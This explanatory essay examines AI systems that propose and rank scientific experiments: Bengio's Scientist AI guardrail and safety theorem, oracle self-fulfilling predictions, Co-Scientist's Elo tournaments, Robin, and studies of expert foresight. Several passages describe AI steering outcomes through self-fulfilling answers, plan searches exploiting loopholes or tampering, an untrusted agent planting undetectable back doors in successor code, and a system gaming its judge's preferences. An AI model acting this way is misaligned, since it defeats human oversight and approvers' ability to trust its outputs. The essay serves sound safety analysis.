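Information gain measures how much an experiment would reveal about a question, whether or not the question matters. Suppose the laboratory has lost track of which of two identical incubators it bought first. Checking the serial numbers would settle this for certain, a gain of 1 bit, nearly twice that of the pump experiment. People therefore have to decide which questions the system should work on, or its best-scoring proposals may be useless.

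This suits an approver with limited expertise. She may not know whether blocking the pumps would distinguish between the two theories, but she can say she would rather understand antibiotic survival than the history of the incubators. It works less well when judging a question's importance takes expertise. A dull question about one membrane protein might determine whether a whole class of drugs can work, and she would need help to see that.

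The score also depends on which theories the system has considered. In the earlier example, ordinary reinforcement learning favoured the one-day colony count, in which a drug that prolongs the cells' sleep could look like one that kills them. Suppose Scientist AI's theories include both "the drug kills the cells" and "the drug prolongs their sleep". Both predict an empty plate after one day, so the one-day count has zero gain for distinguishing them. They predict different results on the fifth day, so the five-day count scores well. The system would recommend the five-day count even if the approver had never suspected prolonged sleep. But if the system's theories also omit prolonged sleep, the score won't reveal the problem with the one-day count.

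### The Predictor and the Scaffold

The 2026 version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separates the model that estimates probabilities (the Predictor) from the code that uses them (the Scaffold). Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, the Predictor returns Q(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability that ideal reasoning from the same data and starting assumptions would assign to *y* given *x*. The Scaffold selects which queries to send to the Predictor and which answers to release.

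The Predictor learns from data rewritten to separate facts from claims. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data record that the company made this statement on a certain date, but leave open whether the product is safe. A journal article's claim that a drug kills dormant bacteria would get the same treatment, while a direct measurement or a proved theorem can go in as fact. The system must consider a claim's truth as one possible reason why someone made it. This gives the Predictor practice at estimating facts that nobody has observed directly, and is meant to keep it from just imitating what people say.

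Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld, then compares the log-odds of the two. If releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the odds would rise about tenfold, an increase of about 2.3 in natural log-odds. A threshold of 0.7 allows the odds to roughly double, so the Scaffold would withhold this answer.

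The comparison assumes that withholding is the safe choice. This is usually true of a proposed experiment, because not running it leaves things as they were. It may be false during an epidemic, when delaying a vaccine trial can also lead to deaths.

### Training without a reward for effects

The main safety idea in the 2026 version is consequence-invariant training. The designers fix the dataset before training, and the training procedure may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor based on what its answers cause or are predicted to cause. The designers also may not choose between saved versions of the Predictor by how well each one forecast events after release, because a version could score well by making events more predictable. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but training does not reward it for causing them.

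Unlike MONA, consequence-invariant training also doesn't use the approver's rating, so the Predictor isn't rewarded for sounding convincing. A laboratory can also use its experimental results more freely, since there is no rating for them to influence. The results go into the next model's dataset as ordinary observations, which that model learns to explain. Earlier answers will have influenced which experiments people ran, but no training run rewards a model for that influence.

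### What the safety theorem assumes

A Predictor that matched the ideal probabilities exactly would have no hidden aims, according to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Real training never quite gets there, and it might pass through a dangerous Predictor on the way. The paper counts a Predictor as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. It then groups possible Predictors by their loss, a measure of how far they are from the ideal, and proves that at any point in training

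P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. *C* is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is only a few lines of algebra, so the safety argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The argument for a small *C* is that training has no signal pointing towards harmful Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio compared making them by chance to winning a game of Go with random moves. If only one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

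The 2026 paper has a similar example about a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 people. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 critical messages for each person, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper gives this number only for a sense of scale. The real chance is probably much higher, because one false belief can cause many errors. For example, a Predictor that is wrong about how people respond to flattery could misjudge most of those messages.

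Nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Even an ideal Predictor needs a further assumption, because many answers that each pass the guardrail might add up to an unacceptable risk.

The theorem also doesn't cover misuse by people or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such mistakes matter a great deal when approving experiments, because a Predictor with no hidden aims might still underestimate the chance that an experiment will breed a dangerous strain, and a single wrong answer could be enough to cause harm. A human approver is supposed to catch these errors, but she may rely on the same incomplete evidence as the Predictor. She can protect against some of them by refusing a whole class of experiments, such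 as any that make a pathogen more transmissible, because that rule does not require her to forecast each result.

Misuse is a different problem, because a truthful answer about weapons is useful to someone who wants to build them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using the guardrail to refuse dangerous questions, but acknowledges that technical measures alone can't solve misuse and also calls for laws and treaties.

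### Confident answers and drifting meanings

An answer might mislead an approver even if the system has no hidden aims, because a model may contain information that never appears in its answers. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting this information out "eliciting latent knowledge", the ELK in the title of Bengio's talk. Bengio does not claim to have solved it. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers will be true, though it might still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out more. That failure is better for an approver, who would miss some good experiments but would not approve bad ones because of confident, false answers.

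This works only if the system uses words as people do. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of unobserved statements would drift. If "this strain is harmless" came to mean something slightly different inside the model, a well-calibrated probability for it could still mislead an approver. He suggested testing whether the system uses such statements the way an ordinary language model does. The 2026 paper proposes checking whether the system's answers stay consistent when someone paraphrases, translates or contradicts a statement.

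### Predictions that make themselves true

Researchers call a question-answering AI an oracle. Much of the earlier work on oracles assumed that a superintelligent one already existed and looked for ways to contain it. Bengio and his colleagues instead want to train an oracle that never develops preferences about the world. An oracle rewarded for its long-term accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable. They would avoid this by training on a fixed dataset, so that future accuracy earns no reward.

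A harder problem is that an oracle's forecast about a research programme can affect whether the programme succeeds, even if the oracle has no such reward. If it gives a programme a 90% chance of success, funders may support the programme and good scientists may join, and it may succeed because of that. A prediction about a single experiment on bacteria will rarely change the result, since the bacteria can't respond to the prediction.

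*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 the correct probability, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. All three answers are accurate, but they lead to very different futures, so an oracle that can choose among them can influence the world without giving a false answer.

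In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed mathematically that a public prediction can remain correct after people react to it. They were answering earlier claims that social events could not be predicted publicly. For an AI oracle, the difficulty is that several different predictions about the same event could each turn out to be correct if published.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, for instance because the system deleted it immediately. The oracle then has nothing to gain by its choice of answer. But as Heitzig points out, the founder will read the answer, so the question describes a situation she will never be in. The first version of the design also lets a second copy of the system check whether revealing the answer would cause harm, without changing the answer.

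The 2026 version lets the Predictor take its own influence into account. A self-consistent answer *q* must satisfy

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*))

The "do" means that the Predictor treats the answer as imposed from outside and predicts what would follow from announcing it. If several values of *q* satisfy the equation, the Scaffold chooses among them by rules that people have written, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. If none does, it can release the value that comes closest. The choice still has real effects, but it is made by code that people can inspect instead of by the trained model.

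The symmetry behind consequence-invariant training also limits what the Predictor can do with such answers. Roughly, if two futures are equivalent given the past and the starting assumptions, training must treat them the same way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* illustrates the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability. The Predictor could therefore steer the marker to +10 by announcing 3/4 whenever it was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and every announcement would be accurate.

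A Predictor with the required symmetry can't consistently steer the marker towards +10. If it leans right at +5, it must lean left by the same amount at −5, which would push the marker away from +10. But the symmetry doesn't prevent it from steering towards 0, because that behaviour is the same when mirrored. The paper requires the training process to be symmetric, and the ideal Predictor is expected to be symmetric too, but a partly trained Predictor may not be.

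Heitzig would remove the oracle's choice by having it report the smallest self-consistent set of probabilities. The calculation starts with the probability of success if the oracle gave no answer, say 0.4. It then adds the probabilities that would result if the founder heard the current set, or any part of it, and acted on that, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. Heitzig uses a theorem by Knaster and Tarski to prove that a smallest self-consistent set always exists.

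If people react to a range no more extremely than to the numbers inside it, and higher forecasts never lower the chance of success, the answer can simply be the range from the starting estimate to the self-consistent answer that repeated announcements would lead to. In the startup example, this would be 0.1 to 0.4. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-consistent answer, which gives 0.1 to 0.9.

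The narrow range leaves out the possibility that a funder's confident backing would make the programme succeed, and the wide range may give her too little information to decide whether to fund it. Somebody must also choose between the two rules in advance. But she could at least see from the wide range that the programme's chances depend partly on her own decision, which she couldn't see from a single number.

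### From answers to plans and agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a scientist who asks for a whole plan instead of a probability could reintroduce goals. Searching for plans that are likely to reach a goal resembles maximising a reward. If the goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, the search may find a loophole in them. A search for an informative experiment might likewise find a way to tamper with the source of the information.

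The researchers would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and describe the AI's own computations as outside the world in the question. They would also have the guardrail check each plan and reject requests with contradictory or extremely improbable premises. Such premises are a problem because the probability of *y* given *x* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *x*, which becomes zero divided by zero if *x* is impossible. Any answer would then fit the training objective, including one that serves a hidden purpose.

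These measures reduce the risk, but they rely on a person or the guardrail detecting the loophole. Nobody can exclude a form of tampering they haven't thought of, and an approver who can't follow the plan is unlikely to catch one that others missed.

By 2026 Bengio was describing Scientist AI as a possible part of an agent. In an April interview, he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had talked mostly about predictors without goals and could have explained this better. He said people could ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. A program that chose actions based on the answers would be the kind of agent that the 2025 paper warned could arise by accident, though Bengio now proposes building it deliberately, with safety guarantees. He thought the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety could extend to such agents,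 but the July 2026 paper leaves their safety to future work.

In the arrangement Lu and Bengio describe, people set the goals, the limits, the unacceptable harms and the acceptable levels of risk, and decide which actions need human approval. The Scaffold proposes an action, and the Predictor estimates its benefits and harms and how uncertain each is. The surrounding software can then allow the action, add restrictions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safer alternative.

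In a laboratory run this way, many experiments would never reach an approver. That may be an improvement if she could not have judged them, and it would leave her more time for the ones she can. But a badly chosen threshold can do more harm than a bad decision on a single proposal, because it affects every experiment the system considers. Approval also depends more on the Predictor, because its estimates determine which decisions she sees.

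The difference between a predictor and an agent matters most when the research is about AI itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that an untrusted agent could propose code for its successor with a back door that people can't detect, so even a careful approver would miss it. Bengio told Wiblin that using untrusted AI to design the next generation was the most dangerous bet developers were on track to make. He would rather developers take advice from a predictor with no stake in the outcome, which has yet to be built.

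### What exists so far

As of late 2026, most of Scientist AI is still theory. The 2025 paper cites working methods for generating theories and assigning them probabilities, but researchers had tried these methods only in narrow fields, on theories short enough for networks far smaller than those of leading AI systems. The 2026 paper specifies what rewriting the training data must achieve, but it gives no finished algorithm and reports no trained Predictor. Its claims about accuracy describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, so they don't show how accurate the first real version would be.

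LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build the system, announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the honest AI as still in development. A version as large as the leading models would cost billions, and critics think it could arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies, in the interview with Wiblin, that the stakes justify trying several approaches even without a guarantee that this one will work.

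The first practical version will probably be a guardrail for other companies' agents rather than a source of experiments. The 2025 paper suggests adapting existing language models for this job in the short term, but warns that they are not perfectly reliable and may have absorbed human-like goals from their training. For now, laboratories that want proposals have to get them directly from such models, which do not separate estimating what is true from choosing what to suggest.

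## Ranking hypotheses for people to choose from

Language models have made hypotheses easy to generate but have done much less to speed up the experiments that test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science*, 2026). On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble noted in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu. A survey like this can't establish that AI caused the backlog to grow, but the finding fits King's prediction that too many hypotheses would create a bottleneck in testing.

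Mathematics has less of this problem. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that a computer can often check a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost, so a program can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis. To choose, they need a list of hypotheses short enough to read, which Google's Co-Scientist produces by making hypotheses compete.

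### From a goal to a pool of hypotheses

Co-Scientist consists of several programs, or agents, that run the same language model with different instructions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that used Google's Gemini 2.0. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can attach hundreds of papers. The system turns this into a list of preferences, constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe.

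A Generation agent then writes the first hypotheses. It searches the literature, simulates debates between experts, and looks for chains of assumptions that would lead to a discovery if each one were true. In later rounds it also looks for areas the existing hypotheses don't cover. The scientist can add her own ideas, which compete with the rest.

Next, a Reflection agent reviews the hypotheses. Its quick first review uses no web search, and the system discards any hypothesis that looks flawed, unoriginal or unsafe. The remaining hypotheses get a full review with a literature search. The agent can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions, check each one separately and decide whether a false one invalidates the hypothesis or can be fixed. In another type of review, it simulates the proposed experiment step by step to find where it might fail.

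When Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas that other scientists had already published, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. The full review can still catch an old idea that the first review lets through, but no later review will recover a good idea that the first review wrongly discards.

### Debates and Elo ratings

A Ranking agent compares the remaining hypotheses in pairs. For the leading ones, it simulates a multi-turn debate about novelty, correctness and testability, then picks a winner. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single short comparison to save computing time. The debates reduce positional bias, a language model's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt.

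The system converts wins and losses into Elo ratings, a method that Arpad Elo developed for chess players. If a hypothesis has rating *R* and its opponent has rating *R*′, its expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*′ − *R*)/400))

This is also its predicted chance of winning if there are no draws. After the match, its rating changes to

*R* + *K*(*S* − *E*)

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is an update factor that sets how much one match counts.

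Each new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1,200. Against an opponent rated 1,300, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or about 36%. With an update factor of 32, a win raises its rating by 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, and the opponent loses the same number. A defeat would lower its rating by only about 12 points, because it was less likely to win.

The Ranking agent gives more matches to new and highly rated hypotheses and tends to pair similar ones, using a map of similarities from a Proximity agent. An Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones, for example by combining two of them, simplifying one or making its experiment more practical. It can also deliberately depart from the existing ideas. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can displace a good hypothesis only by winning matches.

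A Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and adds its advice to the other agents' instructions, without changing Gemini itself. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for drugs against amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. If 90% of reviews mention that a drug can't pass from the blood into the brain, the advice is meant to ensure that every later review covers this problem. A Supervisor agent divides computing time among the other agents and decides when to stop. The scientist then receives a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview of possible research.

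In the leukaemia project, an expert spent less than an hour on the initial prompt, and experts later spent about three hours reviewing the output and choosing what to test. Nearly all the selection happened between these two steps.

### What a rising rating measures

Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and divided each run into ten periods. The rating of the best hypothesis and the average rating of the top ten both rose over time. The judge therefore consistently preferred later hypotheses to earlier ones. The later hypotheses may have been more likely to be true, or just more persuasive in debates.

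The second explanation is plausible because the Meta-review agent's advice draws on which arguments win. Gottweis and colleagues say that the system does not directly optimise the rating, but it can still learn from this advice to produce hypotheses that its judge will pick, without anyone training it to do so.

A high rating can also come from luck. If the judge decided every match by coin toss, ratings with an update factor of 32 would eventually have a standard deviation of about 53 points, and the top-rated of a thousand equally good hypotheses would be rated about 1,370. With such a judge, the ratings of later hypotheses wouldn't rise steadily, so coin tosses can't explain the results on the 203 goals. However, a gap of 20 or 30 points between hypotheses just above and just below a shortlist's cutoff may mean very little.

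Elo ratings also assume that one number can describe a hypothesis's strength against every opponent. Suppose hypothesis A always beats B because it is more original, B always beats C because it has better evidence, and C always beats A because it is easier to test. After enough matches, all three have about the same rating, so the formula gives each about an even chance in every match, even though the winner is certain.

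Some of the team's tests compared the system's judgements with known answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a Reflection agent with search scored an area under the curve of 0.651. This means it would rate a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A reviewer this weak could easily rank a false hypothesis above a true one, though the agent ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the models of late 2026 would probably do much better.

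In a small check against human preference, experts ranked outputs from Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 research goals that the experts had written, without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist came first overall, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. But random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, luck alone would produce a result as good as Co-Scientist's more than a third of the time. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

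Microbiologists also tested Co-Scientist on a discovery they had not yet published. They had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread among many species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer, that the DNA uses the tails of different bacteria-infecting viruses to enter new hosts. This was only one question, though, and the people who wrote it already knew that it had an interesting answer.

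### Thirty leukaemia drugs, five choices

Gottweis and colleagues also used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. The system searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and the team showed oncologists the 30 top-ranked candidates. The oncologists chose five, favouring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse and resistance to treatment. In laboratory tests, three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

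Three successes out of five is encouraging, but that result alone is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Nobody tested the other 25 candidates, so we can't tell whether the oncologists chose better than chance. The team also didn't test a random sample of the original 2,300 drugs, which would have shown whether the ranking helped. Some of the successes also had earlier evidence to support them. Binimetinib, the most striking, had already been tested in a leukaemia trial, where it did little on its own for patients who had received many other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in treatment.

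In a harder test, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts reviewed the list and took the top three, of which one, KIRA6, worked. The researchers measured the concentration that halved cell growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halved growth (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
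| TK6, non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in dose between KG-1a and the control cells. But in two of the four types of leukaemia cell, it took more KIRA6 to stop the cancer than the control cells. The drug might therefore help some patients but harm others' healthy cells at doses too low to treat their cancer. The researchers call all these experiments an early check, and say that success in a dish doesn't guarantee that a drug will work in people.

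### Five picks for the liver

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared the system's choices with a scientist's in a search for ways to prevent the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. They grew tiny pieces of human liver tissue from stem cells, added a protein that causes scarring, and used a fluorescent label to track the cells that produce scar tissue.

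The team asked Co-Scientist for hypotheses about changes that affect which genes are active without altering the genes themselves. It suggested blocking three proteins involved in these changes, HDAC, BRD4 and DNMT1. Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led the work, chose two others from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. Blocking HDAC or BRD4 reduced scarring without poisoning the tissue. Blocking DNMT1 didn't help, nor did blocking either of Peltz's choices.

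Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) presents this as a comparison of five drugs, in which two of the AI's three choices succeeded and neither of Peltz's two did. The comparison was actually of five drug targets. The team tested three compounds against BRD4 and one against each of the others, so a poor compound could have made a good target look useless, and BRD4 had more chances to succeed.

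Even without that difference, five picks are too few to prove much. If exactly two of the five were going to work and luck decided which, both would be among the AI's three picks 30% of the time. One scientist's two choices are also weak evidence about scientists in general. Blocking EZH2 had reduced scarring in mice, so the result in laboratory tissue may have been wrong and Peltz right.

According to Gottweis and colleagues, experts selected the three hypotheses from the top of Co-Scientist's list, so the comparison also wasn't purely between an AI and a person. The study gives good reason to investigate vorinostat, the HDAC-blocking cancer drug that worked, but almost no reason to prefer an AI's judgement to an expert's.

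### Who decided in Robin

Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, automates more of the cycle. *Robin* (2025) describes the system's search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and suggested drugs called ROCK inhibitors to do this. Over repeated rounds of laboratory testing and analysis, it identified one of them, ripasudil, as the most effective compound tested. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for a different form of the disease, but not for this use in the dry form.

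A language model judged the tournament used to nominate Robin's drug candidates. Robin also analysed the results, although its analysis program depended heavily on instructions from experts. The trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts reached the same conclusions from the same raw data. The paper *Robin* suggests that bringing the system's evaluations closer to scientists' judgement might produce good hypotheses more reliably.

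According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about both systems, the two teams say a scientist would always be in the loop. That phrase can cover very different amounts of control. A person who checks Robin's analysis can catch a mistake in the data, but by then the laboratory has already run the experiment. An approver who compares drugs for clearing waste has implicitly accepted that clearing waste is the right approach, and would have to reconsider that choice to notice that a completely different treatment might be better.

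### How a shortlist steers the choice

An approver can choose only from the options she sees, unless she adds her own. In the leukaemia study, the list had 30 drugs, about 1.3% of the 2,300 that the system could consider. If the best drug was not on the list, the oncologists could choose it only if one of them thought of it independently.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that selection begins while a system is still generating hypotheses, because it must decide where to direct its next search or simulation. Co-Scientist holds longer debates about ideas that do well early and refines them more, while ideas that start badly get short comparisons. By the end, the top-ranked idea may look better partly because the system has done more work on it.

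The system also can't use knowledge that isn't in its sources. Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and lacks access to most negative results. If three laboratories had tried an experiment and abandoned it without publishing, the system would rate it as new and promising. An experienced approver may remember those failures, which is one way she can improve the choice even if the system knows far more than she does overall.

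The order of the hypotheses matters because the reviewer's time is limited. Three hours spread evenly over 30 candidates is six minutes each, and a tired reviewer will probably spend more on the first few. If she simply takes the top five, the ranking alone determines which hypotheses are chosen.

Near-duplicates can make one idea seem like a consensus. Suppose 20 of the antibiotic laboratory's 30 proposals are variations on the theory that the surviving bacteria are dormant. A panel choosing five at random would fund about three of them, even if the other ten proposals tested ten different theories. The Evolution agent makes near-duplicates more likely by writing new versions of the top-ranked hypotheses, while the Proximity agent makes them easier to spot by grouping similar hypotheses. But removing near-duplicates can also remove important differences. A proposal to count colonies after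 one day looks almost identical to a proposal to count them after five, yet a useless drug could look like a cure in one experiment and not in the other.

Wording is harder to correct for. The leading hypotheses have won debates, and the system may have rewritten them to be clearer and more practical. It can also format its overview as an American grant application. Careful writing used to be weak evidence of careful thought about a problem, but a language model can write carefully about anything.

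One remedy is to put every hypothesis into the same plain format. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) extracted hypotheses from scientists' own papers and asked the scientists to rate them alongside AI-generated ones. Only 1.4% of the scientists said the extracted versions of their hypotheses were hallucinations, so a rewrite can usually keep the main idea recognisable. It may still lose a detail that matters, such as which day to count the colonies.

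These effects can all occur in a system that has no aims of its own. But a system with aims could use every one of these effects to pursue them, and an approver who checked each claim on the list would find nothing wrong.

AI can also influence what scientists study before it gives them a list of hypotheses. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate when they were exploring new directions. When they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. If a scientist gets her research goal from a chatbot and then gives it to Co-Scientist, AI narrows her options when she chooses the goal and again when Co-Scientist ranks the hypotheses.

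### Designing a better list

A longer list is more likely to include a hypothesis worth testing. If each hypothesis independently has a 10% chance of being worth testing, a list of ten contains at least one 65% of the time, and a list of 30 does so 96% of the time. But an approver with three hours has 18 minutes for each hypothesis on the shorter list and six on the longer one. The longer list is better if she can quickly recognise a good idea. If she needs to read the underlying papers, the extra entries may just make her rely more on the ranking.

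Choosing varied proposals protects against a shared mistake. Five funded projects that all assume the bacteria are dormant may all fail if the bacteria are actually pumping the drug out. Funding three projects on dormancy and two on pumping leaves at least two with the right starting point, provided one of those theories is correct. However, a variety rule sometimes replaces a strong proposal with a weaker one. Variety within one laboratory's list also doesn't guarantee variety across science. Gottweis and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could make research directions more alike, and scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues already reported a tilt toward safer questions.

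Adding a few hypotheses chosen at random from those that passed the safety checks would show whether the ranking works. The laboratory would have to test some of them whatever the approver thought, and ideally she wouldn't know which ones were random. Suppose 60% of top-ranked hypotheses and 30% of random ones would succeed. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 40 tests of each, too many for most laboratories but possible for a group of them sharing results. These tests would take the place of good experiments, and that loss is probably too great where each test is a clinical trial.

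Rejected ideas take less work to include, since someone only has to read them. The system could show a sample of what it discarded, with a one-line reason for each. An approver might see that it rejected an experiment for needing a machine her laboratory has just bought, or for contradicting a paper she knows is wrong. She can often judge such a reason even when she can't judge the whole proposal. The sample should leave out anything rejected as dangerous, such as an experiment that could breed a dangerous strain, because someone could misuse the list.

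The list should also show how confident the system is in each hypothesis, which an Elo rating doesn't do. A hypothesis rated 1,500 has an 85% chance of beating a newcomer rated 1,200 in the next debate, but its chance of being true could be 60%, or 2% if the competing hypotheses are weak. An approver would learn more from separate estimates of how likely each hypothesis is to be true, how much the experiment would cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. She could also see when none of the hypotheses is worth funding.

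A precise number can seem more trustworthy than it is, especially to someone who can't assess the hypothesis herself. A laboratory that keeps the kind of record Zitnik proposes can compare the numbers with results, as it could with Scientist AI's probabilities. If only three in ten hypotheses with a stated 70% chance turn out to be right, the approver has a reason to trust the system's confidence less, even on proposals she doesn't understand.

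## How well experts can judge proposals before the work is done

A laboratory that compares its proposer's stated confidence with later results could test its approver the same way, but few laboratories keep the necessary records. The best evidence on foresight comes from studies in which experts scored research ideas before other people carried them out. These studies are expensive, and most concern AI research, where an experiment is a computer program.

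### Forty-three ideas and a hundred hours each

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the first large study of this kind. The ideas it used came from an earlier experiment, in which human experts and a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each proposed new ways of prompting language models. Other experts scored those proposals without knowing who wrote them.

The team then recruited 43 researchers and gave each one a randomly chosen idea from their preferred topics. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 experts scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

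| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The experts' effectiveness scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.88 points after people tried them, while their scores for the human ideas fell by 0.05. The experts preferred the AI ideas on every measure before the work and preferred the human ideas afterwards, though with only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance. The difference between the two drops is much too large for chance to be a good explanation.

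Much of the drop seems to have occurred because reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and scored the paper that would result. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs that the first group had mostly overlooked.

Some AI proposals were also too ambitious to carry out in three months. One included a study with native speakers of several languages, which had excited a reviewer. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. Researchers replaced human studies in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, which an approver could have caught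 beforehand with a quick search.

If an approver overrates every AI proposal by about two points, the effect depends on what she is deciding. Her ranking of those proposals doesn't change, so her top five are still the right five. But if she approves every proposal above a fixed score, she'll approve too many. And if the AI's proposals compete with her own staff's, she'll pick too many of the AI's.

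Her ranking is only useful if the proposals that score well in advance also turn out well, and in this study they hardly did. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help. The correlation between expected and later effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32, so proposals that scored higher for excitement tended to score lower once they were papers.

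Those correlations are very imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one from about −0.25 to 0.54. The later scores are also opinions, and disagreement among the later reviewers would pull the measured correlation towards zero even if the first group had excellent foresight. So although the study is strong evidence that experts overrated this system's ideas, it is weak evidence about how well they could rank them.

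Some evidence does support expert judgment. Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *HARPA*, compared their own proposal-writing system with an older one. Experts rated the new system's proposals as more feasible, by 0.78 points out of ten. An automated research agent then attempted 40 proposals from each system and completed 20 of the new system's and 11 of the older one's, so the experts had favored the system that did better. Success in this test, though, meant that the agent ran the experiment faithfully and without errors, whatever the result. An expert can partly judge that from the list of materials and steps, but can't tell from the list whether the idea is right. The study also compared the two systems' averages, whereas an approver has to compare individual proposals.

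### Picking the better of two

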